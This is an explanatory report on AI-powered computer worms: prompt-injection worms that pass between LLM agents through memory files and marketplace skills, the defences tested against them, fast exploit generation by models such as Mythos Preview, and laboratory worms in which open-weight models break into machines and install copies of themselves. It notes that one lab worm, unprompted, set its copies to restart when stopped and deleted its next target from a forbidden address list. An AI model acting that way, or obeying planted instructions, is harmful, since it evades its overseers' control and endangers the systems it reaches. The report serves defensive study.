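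The project's original page, *ClawWorm*, reports that the attack succeeded in 64.5 per cent of 1,800 trials across four language models. A later, renamed version, *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), added a fifth model and reported success in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials. The attack succeeded in 84 per cent of trials with Minimax-M2.5 but 40 per cent with Kimi-K2.5. With DeepSeek-V3.2, allowing up to three attempts raised the success rate from 54 to 78 per cent.

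A trial counted as a success if the agent saved the worm's text, acted on it after a restart and later included it in a message, whether or not a second agent was infected. Zhang and colleagues tested spread between agents separately, in 90 chains of up to five hops. When agents retold the text in their own words, it became vaguer, and chains averaged three hops. When they recommended an infected skill, an add-on from a public marketplace, the text stayed intact and chains averaged 4.8 hops. Skills were also the most successful way to infect a single agent, working in 82 per cent of trials. As with npm packages, anyone can publish a skill, and many users will install it without reading it.

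Zhang and colleagues projected what would happen if each of 40,000 agents met five others in every cycle of interaction. An infected agent would infect 4.2 others if the agents used the most compliant model, and two if they used the most resistant. Even if operators cleaned half the infected agents every cycle, between 37 and 58 per cent would stay infected. The projection assumes that every agent uses the same model, keeps the default settings and behaves as it did in a quiet test channel. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real chats are busier and that a person might notice the strange requests. These limitations make the figures a poor forecast of an actual outbreak, though they are still a reasonable warning about the design.

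Zhang and colleagues also tested defences with four of the models. With no defence, the attack's success rate was 65 per cent. Adding warnings to the agent's instructions reduced this to 37 per cent at best. Restricting which commands an agent could run reduced it to zero, but only because the harmful command no longer worked. The agents still saved the worm in 75 per cent of trials and passed it on in 70 per cent. OpenClaw's optional sandbox did stop the worm, because it discards any change to the instruction files at the end of the session. But when they looked at 50 configuration files that owners of real installations had published on GitHub, none had the sandbox switched on. That is a small and unusual sample, since most owners don't publish their settings, but it suggests that a defence which users must switch on themselves will protect few of them.

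### Crossing between different agents

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, May 2026) showed that a worm can also pass between different agent programs. Zha and Wang tested three programs, which they did not name because the makers were still working on fixes. They first used software to search each program's source code for places where saved text returns to the model, and it found 31. They then had language models rewrite the worm's text until its meaning survived summarising and paraphrasing, which had weakened ClawWorm.

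The worm relied on a feature that wakes an agent at intervals to check for unfinished tasks. The agent read the infected task file and posted the worm's text to a shared channel, and another agent saved the text. No human acted after the first message. The worm made three hops within each program and three between different programs. It also passed from an agent with few permissions to one that could run any command.

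Zha and Wang give few measurements and leave most of the detailed figures to a later version. They report complete success with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but both were well behind the leading models by then.

Their proposed defence, RTW-A, starts from the order of events that these worms need:

W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A

Here W(f) is when the agent writes untrusted text to a file f, R(f) is when the model reads it back, A is a risky action such as sending a message, and ≺ means "comes before". Preventing any one of the three stops the worm, so RTW-A blocks whichever one disrupts the user least. The agent cannot change its core instructions while it is running. It may save untrusted text in ordinary files, but cannot read that text back into the model while it has permission to do anything risky. Its long-term memory accepts only short entries in a fixed format. After reading a message from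 outside, the agent loses its risky permissions until somebody approves the action or a separate check clears the text. The software around the model enforces these rules, so a deceived model cannot turn them off.

Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the sequence under these rules. The proof is short. Meeting its assumptions is harder, because the software must intercept every relevant read and every risky action, and must never lose track of which text is untrusted. In tests on one of the three programs, RTW-A blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated. They say ordinary work continued as before. But an assistant that answers strangers' emails would need approval for nearly every reply, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day soon stop reading them.

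### What has happened outside the laboratory

Some tests have been more encouraging. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used automated trial and selection to produce messages that agents would adopt and pass on. Some of these messages made agents run an unknown program or delete files. But adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune, even to messages developed to overcome the warning. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the worm.

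That is much better than Zhang and colleagues achieved with warnings, but the two groups used different models, and a warning about persuasive messages may do little against an infected skill. The choice of model also matters, and a more capable model is not always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every message that asked for a specific action, such as running a program, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to these messages as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

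Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of users at its peak. They found several attempts to start such a worm but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. On their own copy of the site, text-only messages also failed, because the agents were warier of posts than of direct messages and other posts diluted the worm's text.

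Attackers have nevertheless begun to combine the two kinds of worm. The npm packages of February 2026 spread with stolen credentials, as Shai-Hulud did, but they planted instructions in the settings of AI coding assistants to make the assistants collect users' passwords and keys. The packages also contained a disabled component that would have used a language model to rewrite the worm's code and help it avoid detection.

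## Machines that find and repair software flaws

The volunteers who fought Conficker analysed each new version by hand. In 2013 DARPA, which had funded the ARPANET, began a three-year effort to automate such work, from finding a flaw to installing the repair. By 2026, language models were finding flaws in well-tested software much faster than its maintainers could repair them.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

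Seven computer systems met in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, in front of 5,000 people. They competed for nearly $4 million, according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). The organisers had written the contest software and put flaws in it. Each system had to work without human help as it ran its own copies of the same programs, searched them for flaws, attacked its rivals' copies and decided whether to replace its own with repaired versions.

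Crashing a rival's program was not enough. A system had to prove that it could partly control what the program did next, or that it could read a few bytes of secret data. According to lecture slides from the summer school ISSISP (2017), the score in each round was

100 × availability × security × evaluation

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1, depending on how well the program still worked. The organisers needed this score because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. The security score was 2 if no rival had broken in and 1 if any had. The evaluation score started at 1 and rose by a sixth for each rival, out of six, that the system broke into.

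Repairing a program could lose a system points, because the program then scored nothing for one round. Suppose a program works perfectly and its system has not broken into any rival. The program scores 200 points per round until a rival breaks into it, and 100 per round after that. If the system then installs a repair, the program scores nothing for one round and 200 per round afterwards, so the system recovers the lost points one round later and gains from then on. But if the repair slows the program so much that availability falls to a half, the program still scores only 100 per round afterwards, and the system has lost 100 points for no gain. If no rival had found the flaw, the system gives up 200 points for protection it may never need.

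The scoring in the 2015 qualifying round had favoured repair more strongly. According to Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), a system scored zero for any program in which it repaired nothing, but it also lost points if the repaired program worked less well.

A repair could help rivals too. LegitBS (2016), the organisers of a related contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, let every team download the others' repaired programs. In their worked example, one team adopts a rival's version because it also runs faster. A team could also compare the repaired program with the original to locate the flaw. Makers of ordinary software also risk revealing flaws when they release repairs.

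Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize although it did nothing for the last 30 or so rounds. fuzyll (2016), who analysed the raw data, attributes the inactivity to Mayhem taking too long to receive data. Computerworld points out that doing nothing can be a good strategy in such contests while the other systems struggle with problems, and one of them, Rubeus, slowed down after issuing a patch. Mayhem then became the first machine invited to DEF CON's main contest (DARPA, 2016). However, the organisers had written all the programs themselves, so nobody could tell from the result how well these methods would work on real software.

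### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA turned to real software in a second contest, which ran from 2023 to 2025. The systems again had to work alone, but they could now use language models. The organisers planted flaws in open-source programs written in C and Java.

In the August 2025 final, the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37 per cent and repaired 25 per cent. (DARPA originally said there were 70 planted flaws, and that number still appears in some reports.) The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair.

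They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for real flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 were for Java programs. Six of the real flaws were in C, and none of those got a patch. Programmers have been introducing buffer overflows in C code since before the 1988 worm.

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, but a task could be a single proof, a patch or the assessment of somebody else's bug report. The seven teams together spent $359,000 on computing and language models and found 72 distinct flaws, or about $5,000 per flaw. The cost per flaw was higher partly because several teams often found the same one. This is still cheap compared with an expert's time. After the contest, DARPA offered the finalists a further $1.4 million to try their systems on important software, and by March 2026 the systems had found 83 more flaws, Cybersecurity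 Dive reports.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The contest systems were elaborate harnesses designed only to find and repair flaws. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic (2026) claimed that the model had already found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

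One of these flaws had been in OpenBSD, a system known for careful review, for 27 years. Another had been in FreeBSD for 17 years, according to a RunSafe Security executive in TechRadar's *Patch window is officially dead as AI finds bugs faster than humans*. The FreeBSD flaw was the kind that a worm needs, because it let an outsider run code over the network without a password. Mythos Preview also wrote a working exploit for it. FreeBSD is much less common, however, than the Windows systems that WannaCry attacked.

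The exploits alarmed Anthropic more than the flaws did. Operating systems have gained many protections since 1988, and a single flaw seldom gives an attacker full control. It may only reveal where a program keeps something in memory, or let the attacker change one place in memory. Exploit writers call these small gains primitives, and they have to combine several to take over a machine. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could both turn flaws into primitives and combine the primitives into a complete attack. In one of Anthropic's later tests, its public model Opus 4.8 obtained several of the primitives it needed to take over a Windows machine, but could not combine them.

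Anthropic therefore gave the model first to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. It called this Project Glasswing. In June it added about 150 more organisations, from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many competitors to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

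Several partners found far more flaws than usual. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. The partners together found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws within weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

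Schneier (2026) denied in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic asked people to trust it without the details. In May, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, received a Mythos scan listing five supposed vulnerabilities. His team confirmed one, of low severity. In Elektroniktidningen's *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl*, he attributed most of the excitement about Mythos to marketing.

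curl was a hard test, because other AI tools had already led to two or three hundred fixes in the preceding months. But Stenberg and Schneier were both talking mainly about finding flaws, and on that point they may well be right that the gap between models was small. The evidence that Mythos Preview was unusual is stronger for building exploits, although much of it comes from Anthropic.

### Tests on a simulated network

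The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, ran its own tests on a simulated company network that its researchers had built. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, which the researchers estimated would take a person about 20 hours. They gave each model access to the network and told it to attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. On a second network, which included industrial equipment, it got stuck in the ordinary office computers.

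AISI then tested a newer version of the same model, which finished the 32-step network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step network in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could be partly luck.

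A worm that has got past a company's firewall faces much the same task as these models, moving from one machine to the next through several parts of a network. But the models did not copy themselves, nobody was defending AISI's networks, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself and that the tests cannot show how it would do against well-defended ones. The tests support Anthropic's general claim about the model's ability to attack, but they did not check Anthropic's count of flaws.

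In September 2026 OpenAI rated its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as "Critical" for cyber abilities, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI made the rating itself, so it is more like Anthropic's claims than AISI's tests. Still, GPT-5.5 had matched the first Mythos Preview on AISI's network, and Astra followed a few months later, so restricting one company's model could gain defenders only limited time.

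### Waiting for a repair

Finding a flaw does not by itself protect anyone. Somebody has to confirm and report it, the software's maintainers have to write and release a repair, and the owners of the machines have to install it. Anthropic (2026) publishes counts for most of these steps, for open-source software that it scanned with Mythos Preview and its other models. On 2 November 2026 they were:

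| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws from the models | 37,966 |
| Checks by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmations by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Replies from maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repairs by maintainers | 629 |

The outside firms had looked at only one possible flaw in six. Anthropic says that human checking limits how many flaws it can report, and that it has confirmed many more than it has been able to pass on. To try to get around this, it sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, including to those who ask for everything.

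That moves the work to the maintainers, who had repaired about one in eight of the reported flaws. Some of the reports were recent, so the proportion should improve. But maintainers had made only about 200 repairs since the start of September, or roughly three a day, and at that rate the remaining 4,458 would take about four years. The security company Tuskira had found a similar imbalance in the spring, when Anthropic's programme was finding about 25 verified flaws a day and maintainers were repairing one or two. According to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026), maintainers usually acknowledged a report within hours, so they were not ignoring the problem.

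Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck doubts some of Anthropic's numbers. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of individual flaws, which by November marked only 217 as fixed, compared with 629 in Anthropic's totals. The ledger also contained 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic's 94 per cent confirmation rate is less impressive than it seems because it includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix, as *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains.

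Garrity's headline comparison, of 217 fixes with nearly 38,000 possible flaws, is unfair in the other direction. Maintainers cannot repair flaws that nobody has reported to them, and most of the 38,000 are unchecked. His comparison of severity ratings, in the September analysis *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, is more useful. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave that rating to 51.3 per cent. Ratings that mark almost every flaw as urgent are little help to a maintainer deciding what to repair first.

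Companies that repair their own software move faster. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in Firefox in April 2026, compared with a record of 31 for the previous year. Open-source projects often depend on a few volunteers, some of whom asked Anthropic to slow down. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May that the kernel's private security list had become almost unmanageable because researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, went from receiving about nine security messages a month to about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

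curl is a good example of what the flood does to a small team. After Anthropic reported a high-severity flaw in the autumn, Stenberg thought it worth joining the company's new scanning service for open-source projects. Early on 5 November he received a single email claiming 45 vulnerabilities, 44 of them of low severity, along with 23 ordinary bugs. He did not regret asking. As Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, points out, somebody else with a capable model would probably have found them anyway. By 14 November his team had confirmed five of the 45 and judged nearly all the others to be plain bugs, he reported in Stenberg's *Daniel's week* (2026). Those bugs were worth fixing too, but somebody had to examine each one to learn that it was not a vulnerability.

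By then curl had changed how it handles reports. Projects normally keep a vulnerability secret until they have a fix. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public and has kept only the more serious ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, describes this as a matter of survival for overloaded maintainers and hopes outsiders will help assess the flaws. Over 90 per cent of the reports in recent years had been below high severity, so the change should save a lot of work.

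It probably makes sense for curl, but it carries a risk that mattered less before. Attackers can now read about a minor flaw before a fix exists, and a model that is good at combining flaws may build a serious attack from ones that look harmless on their own.

In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to collect reports of flaws and speed up repairs. Red Hat and IBM announced Project Lightwell, a $5 billion effort involving 20,000 engineers, as TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* reports. Both programmes target the right step, since more engineers could check findings and write repairs, but they will also need the trust of the projects that have to accept those repairs.

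### Waiting for the owner

A repaired program then has to reach the machines that run it, which can take longer than the repair. Other projects and companies often include open-source code in their own products, and each must rebuild its version. Tuskira found that a single flaw in the image software ImageMagick could affect eighteen or more packaged variants. Companies also test a fix before installing it, commonly for two to six weeks, because it can break something else. Tuskira estimates three to five months from the private report to an installed fix, though it sells products for dealing with this delay.

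A Red Hat executive told TechTarget that the largest American companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, an official of the US health research agency ARPA-H said at the AI Cyber Challenge that healthcare organisations took 491 days on average, compared with 60 to 90 in other sectors. A system that writes a patch in 45 minutes barely shortens a delay that long.

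Researchers have long allowed for this delay by withholding the details of a flaw. Anthropic follows the usual convention of waiting 90 days after reporting a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch appears. But once a patch is out, an attacker can compare the old program with the new one, as a team in the DEF CON contest could, and work out what the flaw was. For ordinary software this used to take scarce experts weeks. WannaCry appeared 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used.

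Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how quickly Anthropic's models could turn security patches into working exploits. They used 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs programs in web pages. For each patch, the model received the code change and the versions before and after it, but not the original bug report. It first had to crash the old version without crashing the new one, which showed that it had found the right flaw. Then it had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret file.

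Mythos Preview produced a crash for 14 of the 18 flaws, and the first crash took about 12 minutes. It turned eight of them into working exploits in roughly 12 hours, with the first ready in under an hour. Opus 4.8 produced two exploits. Mozilla publishes its code changes before it releases the next version of the browser, and the median wait for these patches was 19 days. An attacker with Mythos Preview could have had the first exploit 18 days before users could install the fix.

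Windows was harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code, so the models had to work from the finished programs. Xiao and colleagues gave them 21 patches from early 2026. Mythos Preview crashed 18 of the unpatched versions within six hours and built eight complete exploits, at about $2,000 each. None of the other models built one. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those. One of Microsoft's faster update services takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of a company's machines, and a machine may not restart to finish the installation until day 11.

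These exploits would not have made a worm. The Firefox tests used only the browser's engine, without the protections in the rest of the browser. The Windows flaws give full control of a machine only to an attacker who already has limited access and can run programs on it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a real campaign also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. They also work for the company that makes the model, and they switched off the safeguards on its public models for the tests. But comparing two versions of a program is not limited to finding these kinds of flaw, and a patch for a flaw that lets strangers in over the network would give an attacker the same kind of help.

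A delay of a few weeks in releasing a worm can prevent an outbreak. Suppose each infected machine would infect three others if nobody had installed the patch. Once 70 per cent of machines have it, each infected machine infects only 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. Patching reached that level about three months after Microsoft released the patch that stopped Conficker's exploit. At that rate, an author who needs three months to write the exploit is too late, but one who needs a day finds nearly every machine unpatched.

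Attackers had not obviously taken advantage of this by the middle of 2026. Garrity said on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of reported flaws had risen sharply in the first half of the year, but the number that attackers exploited was not growing. The Red Hat executive said that, by some measures, attackers now exploit flaws a week before defenders know about them. Both could be true if attackers are moving faster without using more flaws. The steady total is still only weak reassurance, because a worm needs just one flaw.

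Software makers can shorten part of the delay. Mozilla, for example, now releases small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. Xiao and colleagues also want makers to rewrite important programs in languages that prevent buffer overflows and similar mistakes. This would leave fewer flaws to patch, though rewriting old programs takes years.

Installing every fix immediately would close the rest of the gap, but it would also remove the short delay that protects people against worms like Shai-Hulud. That delay will become riskier as models find more flaws, because more new versions will contain an urgent fix, and each day of waiting will give attackers more time to work backwards from the fix to the flaw.

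## Laboratory worms driven by language models

Anthropic could cut off a worm that relied on Mythos Preview, but not one that ran its own open-weight model. Open-weight models that fit on a single machine are much weaker, and earlier tests had mostly found them too weak to be dangerous attackers. But in May and June 2026, two groups published experiments in which such models broke into computers and installed working copies of themselves.

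### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of Toronto, built a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines, which are computers that exist only as software on a larger one. Twenty were ordinary Linux servers and workstations. Five stood in for servers with powerful graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run language models. Four ran Windows, and four simulated small devices such as a printer and a camera. The researchers planted at least one weakness on every machine. Some were well-known software flaws, including the one that WannaCry exploited. Others came from carelessness, such as factory passwords, reused passwords and services that required no password.

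In each of 15 runs, the researchers released the worm from a single machine and let it run for seven days without human help. The worm started without a map of the network or a list of its flaws. Its language model dates from 2025 and fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The researchers did not train the model further and have not named it.

Small models make poor attackers because they lose track of passwords they found earlier, repeat attacks that have already failed and write faulty code. The harness compensates by dividing an attack into stages, giving the model only the information it needs at each stage, and having it check each plan against what has already failed. It also keeps notes outside the model and looks up technical facts in a reference library. Copying the worm to a new machine is mostly routine, so ready-made programs do it and the model handles any problems. Guan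 and colleagues suspect that small models did badly in earlier tests because they lacked facts, and that their judgement was already good enough. They give no figures for the same model without the harness, so this remains a hypothesis.

Most machines in an office cannot run a language model of this size, so an infected printer sends prompts to an infected machine that has a GPU and gets decisions back. If that machine becomes unavailable, another infected machine with a GPU can take over. The attacker therefore doesn't have to run a server, and the victims pay for the computing. WannaCry also spread at no cost to its author.

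### Many failures and many retries

On average, the worm correctly identified the flaw on 31.3 of the 33 machines, gained an administrator's control of 23.1 and installed running copies of itself on 20.4. It therefore broke into 70 per cent of the network. (Guan and colleagues put this figure at 73.8 per cent, but that is the share of the machines whose flaw it had identified.) The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. Because the worm could edit its own code, its records could be wrong, so the researchers also inspected every machine from outside.

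Most individual attempts to take control of a machine failed. Guan and colleagues report a success rate of 44 per cent, an average that gives each machine equal weight. Their results for individual machines add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or about a third. This rate is lower because the worm tried the hardest machines most often. In two thirds of the failures, the model had chosen the right flaw and a suitable method but made a mistake in carrying it out, such as a misplaced quotation mark. In another quarter, it had identified the right kind of flaw but could not locate it.

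The worm made up for this by trying again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one in three chance of success, at least one of four attempts succeeds about 80 per cent of the time. The worm's copies work on different machines at once and return later to those that resisted. Each copy reasons afresh, so it may try something new, and it can use passwords that other copies have found in the meantime. A conventional worm gains little from retrying, because all its copies make the same attempt. Only 9 of 40 attempts on one Windows machine succeeded, but the copies skipped machines that the worm already held, so the worm probably captured it in 9 of the 15 runs.

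Retrying helped much less against the hardest machines. The worm broke into two of them once each, in 54 and 49 attempts. At a success rate of 2 per cent, it would need about 34 attempts for an even chance of breaking in, but it made only three or four per run. The attempts were also not fully independent, because a failed attack sometimes left the target program broken for the next copy of the worm.

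Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training. The worm gained control of them in 41 of 67 attempts. It could do so because its reference library contained public information about the flaws, including instructions for exploiting two of them. Guan and colleagues argue that such a worm could use a new flaw within hours of its disclosure. That is plausible, but their machines had no live connection to the Internet, so the experiment did not show that a worm could find the information itself.

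The worm adapted its attacks to its targets, but it discovered no flaws that defenders did not already know about. Once it had identified a weakness, it succeeded about as often against careless settings and faulty home-made programs (55 per cent) as against published software flaws (52 per cent). Such settings and programs differ from one machine to the next, so a worm's author cannot easily prepare exploits for them in advance. The advantage of using a model is less certain for the published flaws, because Guan and colleagues did not compare their worm with a conventional one carrying exploits for the same flaws.

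### An easy network and a conspicuous worm

Every machine was vulnerable, so the worm never had to search for a weak one. The network was flat, meaning each machine could reach every other, and it had no antivirus software, active firewall or other defence that might have interfered. The researchers also gave the worm working logins for three of the machines. All of this made spreading easier than it would be in a well-run company.

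However, the researchers also limited the worm by giving it no means of hiding and leaving out improvements that would mainly have helped it avoid detection. A real attacker would use a stealthier worm against a harder network, and the experiment cannot show which difference would matter more.

The worm took about five days to infect half the network, whereas Slammer infected nearly every vulnerable machine on the Internet in ten minutes. The laboratory worm was slow because it had to query the model hundreds of times for each target. The number of infected machines also rose at a roughly steady rate at first, instead of growing exponentially as in a simple epidemic. One likely reason is that the computing power available to run the model did not grow as the worm spread. The 15 simultaneous runs shared 30 GPUs, so each run could make only about ten queries at a time, however many copies of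 the worm it had. In a real outbreak, the worm might speed up by capturing more GPUs, but it might also start with only one and be slower than it was in the laboratory.

Because of this shared pool, the main runs did not test whether the worm could run its model on stolen GPUs. In a separate test, the researchers gave the worm administrator passwords for the five GPU machines. It installed the model and started a working copy of itself in 68.8 per cent of 32 attempts. When the new copy could use a model running elsewhere, 93.8 per cent of attempts succeeded.

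Guan and colleagues also claim that defenders cannot stop the worm by removing any single machine. That is true of the design, but in the 15 runs every copy sent its queries back through the copies before it to the machine where the outbreak had started, so disconnecting that machine would have left all the others without a model.

Some of the worm's behaviour surprised its makers. In two runs it arranged for its copies to restart if somebody stopped them, without being instructed to. This is a small step towards anticipating what a defender will do. On other occasions it removed its next target from a list of addresses it was not allowed to attack. The barriers that kept the worm inside the laboratory still held, because they ran outside the virtual machines, where it could not reach them.

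In another run, the researchers accidentally included the network's administrator passwords with the worm. The worm found them, shared them among its copies and spread much faster. After 80 hours the researchers stopped every copy except one they had overlooked, which spread through the network again. They left this run out of their results, but it still illustrates the danger of passwords that work on every machine and of missing even one copy when cleaning up an outbreak.

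### Palisade's experiment

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, had published a narrower test four weeks earlier. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model could break into a server and install a complete copy of itself there. Each copy had to include the model's parameters, which took up as much as 119 gigabytes, so that it would not depend on another machine for decisions.

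The researchers told the model which server to attack. The server ran a web application with one easy flaw, which the model had to find and exploit to get a username and password for the machine itself. It then had to copy its parameters and harness to that machine and start the new model. An attempt counted as a success if the new model answered questions.

The applications had four classes of flaw between them, all common in real software. The first let an attacker bypass a check that relied on a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. The second let text from visitors run as part of the program that builds web pages, and the third, SQL injection, let such text run as database commands. The fourth, broken access control, was a failure to check properly who was allowed to see what.

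The main comparison used the first flaw. The table leaves out attempts in which the model refused to take part.

| Model | Type | Attempts | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | open-weight | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | open-weight | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | open-weight | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open-weight | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | closed | 36 | 2 | 6% |
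| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | closed | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | closed | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 36 | 12 | 33% |

The closed models had no access to their own parameters, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead of copying themselves, and continued to run on their makers' computers. Air and colleagues included the closed models to estimate what open-weight models might soon be able to do. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, nine months after Opus 4, so the improvement was rapid.

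Counting refusals as failures would change some of these figures a great deal. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 requests, and its success rate would fall to 15 per cent. But leaving refusals out better reflects the danger from open-weight models, because rewording a request could get around their refusals, and an attacker can retrain such a model to stop it refusing.

In Palisade's tests, installing a copy was harder than breaking in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 attempts but produced only two working copies. The Toronto worm failed in most attempts to take over a machine, but copied itself to 88 per cent of those it did take over. The results differ mostly because the tasks did. Palisade's applications were easier to attack, while the Toronto worm had ready-made tools for copying and usually did not have to install a model.

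### Copies that make further copies

A worm must keep spreading from the machines it infects, so Air and colleagues saved successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and set them to attack a second server and then a third, each with a different flaw. The success rate fell from 19 per cent at the first step to 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. It fell because the copies more often failed to install a working model after taking control of the target. They took control in over 90 per cent of attempts at the later steps, compared with 64 per cent at the first.

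At those rates, a copy would have to attack between 11 and 16 servers to produce one successor on average. Such a worm would therefore die out unless each copy could find that many suitable targets before somebody removed it.

The researchers also tried an unbroken chain of copies, using Qwen3.6-27B on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave the model on the first machine one instruction and then left it alone. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes it had made a copy of itself on the second machine, which made one on the third, which made one on the fourth. Air and colleagues describe only one such chain, which is too few to estimate how often this would happen.

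The chain was much faster than the Toronto worm, partly because each machine already had the address of the next victim and every victim had a GPU. Air and colleagues think that finding GPU servers that are reachable and easy to break into would be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Guan and colleagues stress that manufacturers have shipped millions of suitable GPUs. However, a worm can only use GPUs that it can reach, and many are in data centres with professional security staff. The Toronto design needs fewer GPUs because one can serve many infected machines.

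### Tests since June

By December 2026 nobody appeared to have published an independent replication of the Toronto worm. Replicating it would be difficult because Guan and colleagues withheld the code, the name of the model and much of the harness, for good reasons, and offer access only to researchers the university has vetted. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed when it came out. Palisade published its test setup, so its results are easier to check.

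The closest later work came from Anthropic, which reported in October on two parts of a possible worm for cheap household devices. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, a model with 9 billion parameters set up a running model on eight of nine kinds of hardware. A larger model ran across 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, which is too slow for a worm that needs hundreds of long answers for each target.

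Anthropic then put an agent on one of eight simulated Android devices and had it spread to the rest. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 was far too big for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on them. No other open-weight model Anthropic tested could complete the sequence without its help. Tom's Hardware rightly concludes that nobody has yet shown a small model copying itself across household devices.

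The devices also had no passwords, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. Anthropic expected small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, with infections doubling over days instead of minutes. In one test, copies inherited notes from earlier attempts, and their success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. If the same happens with harder targets, such a worm would improve as it spread, which no earlier worm has done without new instructions from its author.

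Household devices are attractive targets because many are never patched. Schneier told Scripps News that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy another. A conventional botnet called Kimwolf had already infected more than two million devices, mostly cheap Android television boxes.

### Whether patching still works

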